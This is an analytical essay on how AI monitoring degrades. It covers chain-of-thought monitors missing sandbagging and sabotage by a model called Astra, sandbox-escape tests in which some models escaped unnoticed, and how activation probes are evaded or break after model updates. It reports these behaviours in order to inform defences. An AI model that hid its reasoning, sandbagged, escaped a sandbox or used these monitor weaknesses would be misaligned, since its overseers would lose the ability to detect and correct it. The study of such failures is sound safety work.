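An attack leaves traces in the model's actions, so the monitor that read the actions caught it whatever the reasoning contained. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, produces only a wrong answer or a faulty program, which looks the same as an honest mistake. If the reasoning doesn't reveal the intention, a monitor has little other evidence of it.

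The live system's first layer caught almost no sandbagging on the knowledge questions, even when Astra did not try to evade it. This layer had almost no recall to lose, so it would meet any limit on lost recall but fail a minimum recall requirement.

OpenAI also used a monitor built to detect sandbagging from a model's reasoning. On the knowledge questions, its recall was below 11% on Astra when Astra had been told to evade, compared with nearly 100% on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's sandbagging, and there is no comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not underperform on them even when asked. The tests were fairly small (400 questions and 50 coding tasks), but a gap of almost 90 points on the knowledge questions is far too large to be noise.

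In the attack test, the monitor's recall from the reasoning alone also fell substantially when OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning but did not instruct it to evade. The same information made little difference to sandbagging on the knowledge questions. Awareness of a monitor therefore seems to affect Astra's reasoning in some situations but not others, so a company would have to test its own situation.

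The results also depended on what counted as a catch. In tests of sabotage against simulated copies of OpenAI's services, a sensitive monitor that read the full record missed almost nothing, but Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons OpenAI's security staff. If the invented company relies on staff to stop sabotage, it should count a case as caught only when the alert is serious enough to summon them.

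Astra did much worse when the hidden task was hard enough to need written reasoning. OpenAI gave it difficult maths problems to solve secretly during programming work, and a monitor that read everything always detected this.

### OpenAI's case for releasing the model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the system card, acknowledges that under adversarial conditions, models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning. It gives two reasons to think the danger is limited for now.

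OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary text, so evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The maths test supports this, but UK AISI's results suggest that the range of such tasks is growing. If it grew again as much as it did from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the next model would be able to carry out many more kinds of sabotage, even if it were no better at disguising its reasoning.

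OpenAI also says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence for better behaviour comes from a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in that comparison by reading the models' reasoning text, which has become less informative. If the monitor's recall on Astra were a little under half its recall on GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often.

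Other tests avoid this weakness by counting actions. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted off-limits system in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. But Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before release, found that in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting, the model wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

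In the system card, OpenAI says that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no figure for the limit but promises more detail in the following months.

### What makes reasoning easier to control or avoid

When OpenAI released Astra, it was still looking for the cause of the rise in controllability. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text by grading it, and quite confident that the model's architecture was not the cause. It had noticed that controllability increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in its previous models, and that the increase went together with a greater ability to act or answer without written reasoning.

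On 10 November, OpenAI researchers published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). It examines two proxies for monitorability, which are controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Different parts of a model's development affected them:

- Models did better without written reasoning if their base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it was better at predicting text. Some changes of architecture had the same effect.
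- Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability.

The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March result, in which controllability in a small open model fell by more than a factor of ten during such training. Both can be true if the effect depends on the model or on what the training rewards, so a developer can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

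The finding about base models is probably more worrying, because developers try to lower perplexity to make models more capable, and this may make them harder to monitor even if nobody trains them to hide anything. Pachocki and colleagues call the two proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

It is uncertain how closely either proxy tracks evasion. Инк, a Russian business publication that covered the study, reported that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at controlling its reasoning and at doing without it, so comparing the two can't show which ability matters more. The decline in ordinary conditions, where Astra mostly just wrote less, suggests that doing without reasoning matters more.

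### The UK AI Security Institute's December paper

UK AISI had expected something like this. In their May 2026 report, Taylor and colleagues concluded that the properties current oversight depends on are likely to erode without effective intervention. They advised developers to track and report changes in these properties, and to invest in newer techniques as fallbacks.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed this up on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), with results from the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), gives the main figures.

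The paper gives a higher estimate of Astra's ability to do maths without written reasoning than the September tests did. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had managed problems longer than about 6 minutes. Both sets of estimates put Astra roughly seven to nine times ahead of earlier models. The figures cover only maths, and nobody has shown how to use them to estimate how difficult a sabotage plan a model could carry out without writing anything down.

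Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. These results come only from tests with explicit instructions, and the paper has no data on how often models omit content in real use.

In one test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach and do. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for the newest model in the study, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

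The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to take part. Out of every 100 runs, Mythos attempted an escape in 36 and escaped unnoticed in about 16. The 16% describes how often this version would escape unnoticed if someone asked it to, while the 45% is more relevant if the model is already trying to escape or a user has found a way round its refusals. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure describes the product that customers use.

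The 45% counts only attempts that both succeeded and went unnoticed, so it isn't the monitor's miss rate. The monitor would have caught 55% of the escapes if every attempt had succeeded, but none if only 45% had. The rise from under 15% could reflect greater skill at escaping as much as at avoiding notice. Comparing this result with a ceiling on lost recall would require knowing how many escapes the monitor caught.

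The monitor did much better on difficult escapes. It caught nearly all of those that required the most complicated actions, perhaps because a long series of unusual actions gives a monitor more to detect.

### When a passed test expires

Suppose the invented company had tested its monitor on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that an instruction to evade lowered recall by less than the company's ceiling of 12 points. It then switched to Astra without changing the monitor or its settings. If the monitor behaved like OpenAI's sandbagging monitor, it would lose almost 90 points of recall on the day of the switch, and the company could not have predicted this from the earlier result.

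A pass therefore applies to one model, on one date, at one effort setting, since Astra reasons much more briefly at medium effort than at high effort. Even within a model family, a result can go out of date quickly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that in some tests the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does.

The company should repeat the full test whenever it adopts a new model or version. A developer still training a model produces too many versions for this, so it needs a quicker measurement to decide when to run the full test. The best one is probably the share of the developer's own tasks that the model can complete without written reasoning. That share limits how much a monitor of reasoning could detect, and measuring it requires no examples of misbehaviour. The developer might commit to repeating the full test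 whenever the share rises by 5 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, a rise from 20% to 25% would be more than two and a half standard errors, so noise alone would rarely trigger a test.

Two other changes should also trigger a new test:

- A rise in controllability at the same reasoning length matters if the threat model includes a model that tries to evade the monitor.
- A fall in the typical length of reasoning, or a rise in the share of empty reasoning, matters even if the model isn't trying to evade anything, because it was the main reason for Astra's decline in ordinary conditions.

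A company that buys access to a model may be unable to make some of these measurements. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. Outsiders also usually see only summaries of the reasoning, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Customers would then have to rely on published figures from the developer or a government institute.

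Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety group, proposes that developers regularly report externally verified information on how far their architectures allow models to reason or communicate without text. For example, an architecture that lets a model pass its internal activations from one step to the next could remove much of the model's need to write out its reasoning. Customers could learn of this risk from the reports before their monitors lost any recall.

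A retest also has a weakness if the model can change how easy it is to monitor. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, a monitor caught a smaller share of its cheating, while GPT-5.6 Sol's results barely changed. Astra seemed unable to make itself more monitorable than usual, which is mildly reassuring. But a model that reasoned openly in tests and tersely elsewhere would pass a test that didn't reflect its normal behaviour. The company can check for this by comparing the length of the model's reasoning in the test and in live use on similar tasks.

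According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more than ever because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

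Monitors caught a great deal in these tests, especially when they could read actions as well as reasoning. Even a monitor that exceeds its ceiling on performance loss can help stop sabotage if another layer of protection covers what it misses. For sandbagging, where actions reveal little, that layer would have to use other evidence. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

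## When an attack on activations refutes a linear probe

A linear probe reads a model's activations, so a model can't evade it just by leaving a plan out of its written reasoning. But *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's activations can look harmless to many kinds of monitor, including probes, while the model still behaves harmfully. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) and *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) later found that retrained probes could recover some of the lost detection, and that models could evade probes that weren't used in their training.

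Whether such results refute a company's probe depends on what the company claimed. Some attacks require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does. A company that keeps its weights private and promises only to catch harmful requests from ordinary customers could accept these results and keep its claim. The results would be much harder to reconcile with a claim that the probe reveals what the model is really thinking.

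### Five claims about one probe

The invented company runs a linear probe that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. It could make any of these claims about it:

| Claim | What the company asserts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The probe works on requests from people who are not trying to evade it |
| Outsiders | The probe resists people who can use the model but don't have its weights |
| Weight holders | The probe resists people who have a copy of the weights |
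| Training | The probe still works after training that rewards the model for evading it |
| Representation | The probe reads the internal state in which the model itself registers that a request is an attack |

Unlike the representation claim, which is about why the probe works, the other claims are about how well it works, so each needs a fixed false positive rate and a limit on how much recall the probe may lose.

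### Which failure refutes which claim

In every row of this table, the model still carries out harmful requests, but the probe's recall on them has fallen by more than the company allowed.

| Cause of the lost recall | Ordinary use | Outsiders | Weight holders | Training | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Not tested | Weakened |
| Requests devised by outsiders | Refuted only if ordinary users write similarly | Refuted | Refuted | Not tested | Weakened |
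| Requests devised using the weights | Refuted only if ordinary users write similarly | Refuted only if outsiders can reuse them | Refuted | Not tested | Weakened |
| Training that rewards evasion | Not tested | Not tested | Refuted if they can get the altered model monitored | Refuted | Disputed |
| An ordinary model update | Refuted for the new version | Refuted for the new version | Refuted for the new version | Probably refuted | Not refuted |

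If ordinary rewording lowers recall too far, the claim about ordinary use is false. Outsiders and weight holders can reword text the same way without special access or skill, so the claims about them are false too. The training claim isn't affected, because the model hasn't changed. The representation claim becomes less plausible, because a model that can carry out a reworded request presumably still represents what kind of request it is. The collapse Kumar measured when deceptive answers changed style is evidence against the representation claim, but it isn't conclusive, because a probe can read the right state and still miss cases for another reason, such as averaging its scores over a very long prompt.

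Requests devised by outsiders refute the claim about outsiders if recall falls too far within the number of tries the claim allows. A single missed request refutes it only if the company promised to catch everything. People with the weights can send the same requests, so the claim about them fails as well. The claim about ordinary use can survive, because wording that only an attacker would choose has almost no effect on average recall. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, tested a probe for high-stakes conversations without access to the model's internals, and found recognisable patterns in both its misses and its false alarms. If such a pattern matches the way many customers write, the claim about ordinary use is also in doubt. These requests again leave the training claim unaffected, and they weaken the representation claim for the same reason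 as before.

If someone uses the weights to devise a request that the probe misses, the claim about weight holders is false. The claim about outsiders is also false if the request works when someone pastes it into the company's public service, because outsiders can reuse the text even though they couldn't have found it themselves. If the request works only for someone who controls the computer on which the model runs, the claim about outsiders stands. Ordinary use is affected only if customers happen to write like that. The result is not evidence about training, but it counts against the representation claim more heavily than ordinary rewording does if the attacker searched specifically for cases in which the probe's reading doesn't match the model's behaviour.

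Training that rewards evasion produces a different model from the one the company's customers use, so it doesn't test the claims about ordinary use and outsiders unless the company deploys the altered model. People with the weights can train their own copies, but they defeat the company's probe only if they can get an altered copy running in the system that the probe monitors. The training does refute the claim about training itself, but only for the kind of probe tested. Gupta and Jenner found that some probe designs withstood this training much better than others.

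An ordinary model update can also make a probe fail without any attacker. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. The table shows four of their 18 comparisons.

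| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B chat model to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final stage of training | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |

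The probe lost 37 points of recall on Mistral's version 0.2, three times the 12-point ceiling in the earlier example. Its false positive rate also fell to about a twentieth of its former value. AUROC hardly changed, which suggests that the scores had mostly shifted down together and that a new threshold would recover much of the recall. But the company's customers would still have had the old threshold, so for the new version the claims about ordinary use, outsiders and weight holders would all be false.

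The update doesn't refute the representation claim, because that claim is about the model the company trained the probe on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that probes retrained on an updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the model usually still distinguished the cases, but along a different direction in its activations. The update casts more doubt on the training claim. If a probe fails after training that didn't reward evasion, it would probably also fail after the same amount of training that did, although only a direct test could settle that.

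### What a silent probe shows about the model's own representation

The representation claim is attractive because it seems to make evasion costly. If a model has to register that a request is an attack in order to help with it, and the probe reads that state, then anything that silences the probe should also make the model less helpful to the attacker. A critic who silences the probe while the model goes on helping can argue against this in three steps:

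1. If the probe reads the state that the model relies on to help with attacks, it should respond whenever the model helps with one.
2. The model helped with an attack and the probe did not respond.
3. The probe therefore reads something else, such as a tone or topic that usually accompanies attacks.

The company might deny that the harmful behaviour persisted. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, used probes to train safer models. After the training, one model treated a request for bomb-making instructions as a question about cooking and gave a harmless recipe. A probe would be correct not to flag that answer. The critic therefore needs to measure the behaviour independently of the probe, for example by having people or another model grade the answers.

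The company might also reply that the attack changed the model. The probe would then have read the original model's representation of attacks correctly, before training produced a model that represents them differently. This reply fails if only the request changed and the weights stayed the same. The company could still say that the model has several states that register attacks and that the probe reads one of them. That may be true, but the company would then be conceding that reading one state is not enough to detect the behaviour.

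If the weights changed, the company can test its reply by fitting a new probe to the altered model. It also needs a comparison model that had the same amount of training without a reward for evasion, because ordinary training can also make a probe fail. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that the performance of probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A simple conversion between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

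In the invented company's case, the results might look like this:

| Model | Recall of the old probe | Recall of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| After ordinary training | 60% | 79% |
| After training that rewards evasion | 15% | 75% |

Ordinary training lowered the old probe's score by 20 points, so only the further 45-point drop counts as an effect of rewarding evasion. The new probe's score of 75% means the altered model still separates attacks from harmless requests, which supports the company's account of the original model. If the new probe had scored only 20%, the company couldn't tell whether the model had stopped representing attacks in a form that a linear probe can read or had learned to disguise them from linear probes in general. McGuinness and colleagues' results raise this problem for the company, because their models also evaded probes trained on the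 finished models.

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers obtained the more favourable result. When they trained models against fixed probes, those probes stopped detecting harm, although a separate grader still scored harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newly fitted probes could still detect it. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, new linear probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on harmfulness, about the same as on the original models.

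An AUROC in that range shows that the property is still present, but it is too low for a good monitor. If the scores for each class follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a recall of about 20% to 30% at a 1% false positive rate. A company could therefore be right that its model still represents harm, yet have no probe that meets its recall floor.

Even when a new probe works well, the company's reply at most defends its claim about the representation in the original model. The company wanted that claim as a reason to think that a model would become less capable if it learned to evade the probe. If training can move the representation without making the model less capable of harm, the claim no longer supports that conclusion. The company should then describe its probe as a detector that works on one version of the model and stop suggesting that a model can't evade it.

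To support the representation claim, the company would have to show that changing the state the probe reads also changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way. High recall shows only that the probe detects attacks in the company's tests.

### How hard testers should try to defeat a probe

The strictest standard comes from research on image classifiers, where attackers slightly alter a picture to make the classifier mislabel it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence should face the strongest attack that its threat model allows. Without a threat model, they write, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". A claim that places no limits on the attacker is false from the start, because anyone who controls the company's computers could switch the probe off. But if the company can add limits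 after each successful attack, no attack can refute its claim.

Random testing can't replace a deliberate attack because it may miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker would search for one. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed after studying the particular defence, because attacks that worked on older defences may fail on a new one for superficial reasons.

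They advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep some information secret, but only if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by using the system. A probe's weights may not meet either condition. A replacement trained on similar examples would probably resemble the old probe, and customers who can see which requests the company blocks learn something about the probe each time. A company with a closed model can reasonably assume that outsiders lack the model's weights, but it shouldn't assume that they don't know it uses a probe.

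Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated threat model can be valuable research but "is not a break of the defense". In image research, the threat model often limits how far each picture may change. Text has no equally natural limit, so the company would do better to require that the model still carries out the harmful request. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malicious software, which must keep its malicious behaviour after it is altered.

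Defenders have a poor record of testing their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences that their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a strong defence must withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. No test can establish that directly, so a pass should always be provisional. It is also worth paying outside testers who have no stake in the result. This work concerns a different kind of system, but there's no obvious reason to expect the inventors of probes to be better at attacking their own work.

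Schulz instead bases how hard to test on whether a safety case relies on the monitor during live use or only while a developer tests the model before release. For live use, he argues, testers should give the model every resource that a prompt could supply, including explanations of the monitor and strategies for evading it, because a widely used model will probably come across such material eventually. Before release, the developer can keep that material out of the tests, so a monitor may be good enough for this purpose even if some prompt could defeat it.

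Schulz wrote his rule for monitors of reasoning text, and it needs some adjustment for probes. A model that reads about how to hide its reasoning can try to do so in its next answer, but the company would have to test whether the model can also change its activations on request. The main idea still applies. The same probe needs to resist determined users if the company relies on it to block live requests, but it may not need to if the company uses it only to search its own test results for signs of deception.

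Misses matter no less before release, even though the standard for evasion is looser there. A live probe that misses a request lets one attacker get help, but if a probe misses a dangerous tendency before release, the company may give the model to millions of people. The developer can therefore relax its assumptions about what the model has seen, but not its requirements for recall. It also has to consider how the model was trained, because a model rewarded when a probe didn't fire may evade that probe even in an ordinary test. Schulz calls it an open problem to compare the pressure applied in such tests with the pressure in a model's actual training.

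On a less strict view, a probe is only a low-compute first filter for a slower reviewer, as in OpenAI's system, so it doesn't matter much whether a determined attacker can defeat it.

The earlier example supports this view. With 90% recall and a random 5% sample, the system catches up to 90.5% of bad requests, and at a 1% false positive rate the reviewer reads about 6% of traffic. If an attack stops the probe from flagging any bad requests, only the random sample is left, and it catches 5%. Without a probe, a reviewer who read a random 6% of traffic would catch 6%. Compared with that, the probe raises the share caught by more than 84 points when nobody evades it and lowers it by about one point when everybody does. On these figures, removing the probe because someone had found a way around it would be foolish.

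However, the comparison with random review is reassuring only if the company never relied on the probe to catch 90.5% of attacks. If it released a more dangerous model because it expected that catch rate, a fall to 5% is a disaster. The argument also fails if the reviewer sees only what the probe flags, because an attack on the probe then defeats the whole system.

A company that adopts the layered view should stop claiming that the probe resists attackers and instead make a claim about the combined system. Carlini and colleagues' standard then applies to that claim, so testers should try to get past all the layers together. Schulz's distinction helps them decide which attackers to imitate. The company can't use the other layers to excuse a weak probe until someone has attacked those layers too.

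### One probe in three deployments

Suppose researchers publish an attack that requires the model's weights and lowers the probe's recall from 80% to 10%. The implications for the company depend on how it uses the probe.

If the company keeps its weights private, it needs the claims about ordinary use and outsiders to hold. The published attack refutes neither claim unless someone can turn it into a request that works through the public service. The company should still have testers attack the probe, giving them the same access as a customer, knowledge of the probe's general design and a stated number of tries. Blandfort and Graham's results show that people without the weights can find real weaknesses.

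Some companies also let customers train a closed model on their own examples, which changes the weights even though the customers never see them. Duan tested probes on two open models after 12 kinds of update. After this kind of training, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the training method. It fell that much in only about 2% of cases when the update just stored the weights at lower precision. Across all the updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a drop of that size in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detected whether the model would refuse. A company that offers custom training therefore has to retest the probe on each adapted model, or exclude those models from its claim and monitor them in some other way.

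If the company publishes the model's weights, people who download them can run the model without the probe, so they don't need to disguise anything. The probe is therefore no evidence that downloaded copies are safe, however well it resists attack.

A probe can still protect a service that hosts the open model for other people. Because every user can study a private copy, the host needs the claim that the probe works against people who hold the weights. The published attack refutes that claim if its results carry over to the hosted copy. Keeping the probe private offers limited protection because attackers can train a similar one on the same public model. Attacks that alter the weights matter less here because they change the attacker's copy, which the host's probe doesn't monitor unless the host lets users upload their own versions.

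If the company is still training the model and uses the probe to watch for dangerous tendencies, the pressure on the probe comes from training, not from an outside attacker. The company needs the training claim if the probe's score affects the reward, and may need it even if the score doesn't. If staff discard each version of the model that triggers the probe and continue with one that doesn't, they favour versions that evade it. Schulz describes this selection effect for monitors of reasoning text, and it should also apply to probes.

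The published attack is a warning for this deployment, but the company should measure what its own training does to the probe, which is a better test. Dingeto concludes that anyone who uses a probe on a model in training needs a procedure for recalibrating it. The company could fit a new probe at regular intervals, using labelled cases that never influence the model's training, and compare its recall with the old one's. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the company can replace the old one. If neither works, it should stop relying on probes for that run.

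Using a probe in training is not always a mistake. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, updating the probes throughout training made the models less harmful. Training against a single linear probe also raised the honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The researchers see this as evidence against a blanket ban on training with such tools. But many of the answers that counted as less harmful were garbled, and at most 1% were explicit refusals. They also leave open whether the results would hold under stronger optimisation. A company that trains this way should keep a separate set of probes that has no effect on training, since a score that training pushes down is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe.

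### Why the company must declare the scope before the test

Every successful attack has some feature that a company could call unrealistic. If a tester gets past the probe after 400 tries, the company can say it only claimed the probe would withstand 200. If the tester knew the company used a linear probe, the company can say real attackers wouldn't know that. Each limit might be reasonable, but choosing it after seeing the result lets the company dismiss evidence against its claim. Before the test, the company should therefore write down its threat model, including the number of tries, and how it will judge whether the harmful behaviour persisted.

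A declaration also protects the company from unfair criticism. If the company said before the test that its claim excluded people who had the model's weights, a critic whose attack needed them hasn't refuted that claim. The critic may still have shown that the claim is too narrow to be of much use, which is sometimes a more serious criticism than a refutation.

Shire and Kim's paper shows how this can work. They excluded attackers who write new prompts or adapt to one of their checks. They also recorded their predictions and reported every outcome, including the failures. One prediction was that no single attacker could get past two automatic checks on an updated model. Their simulated attacker did so for one of three targeted categories of harm, in three of five attempts, and they reported the prediction as refuted. A further check that used labelled harmful prompts caught every such case,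 but they added it after seeing the results, and no attacker had tried to adapt to it. Its success is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction that survived. Shire and Kim kept the predictions in their own repository, and an outside registry would have been more convincing.

An exclusion usually depends on a fact that can change. For example, ruling people with the weights out of scope makes sense only while outsiders don't have them. The company should state that fact alongside the exclusion and say what it will do if the fact stops being true.

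In the simplest example, someone steals the weights and publishes them. Outsiders then have the weights, so attacks that the company had excluded now count. The company can't reverse a leak, so it would help to have already tested the probe against people with the weights. A poor result wouldn't refute a claim limited to outsiders without the weights, but the company would learn how much protection it would lose in a leak and how quickly it would need another layer. Theft by an employee has the same effect on a smaller scale, and the company may not find out.

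An attack can also come back into scope if someone can develop it on an open model and then use it on the company's closed one, which seems most likely when the two models are related. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes from four base models on two successors of each. The direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main test set the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If a probe still works on a related model, the two models probably represent harmful requests in similar ways, so a disguise that works on one might also work on the other. The study didn't test whether disguises transfer. A company that built its closed model on an open one should check known attacks on the open model against its own probe before excluding them. If one works through the public service, it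 refutes the claim about outsiders, even if finding it required another model's weights.

Ordinary training can have the same effect as an attack. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen wanted safer models, but when they trained against fixed probes, the probes stopped flagging harm that persisted. Shire and Kim's Mistral update halved recall even though no one had trained against the probe. A company can't dismiss such losses by saying that its threat model excludes attackers who change the weights, because here the company changes the weights itself. Its claim about ordinary use should include any recall lost through its own training or updates.

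The company can check for these losses after each update without waiting for an attack. Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only stored harmless prompts. It estimates how much the false positive rate has changed by comparing the average and spread of the prompts' scores before and after the update. In the first group of updates they studied, the check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised no alarm in 90% of the others. A rule based on large drops in AUROC caught 2%. The check isn't designed to measure recall, and it missed their simulated attack on a single category of harm. It also depends on the harmless prompts being trustworthy. If the company uses the same prompts to reset its threshold, an insider who tampers with 1% of them could leave the probe catching fewer than 2% of harmful requests.

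To retest a new version, the company therefore also needs a private set of labelled harmful requests, with enough in each category to measure recall separately. The rejection rule should apply whether a loss comes from an attacker, a routine update or the company's own attempt to make the model safer.
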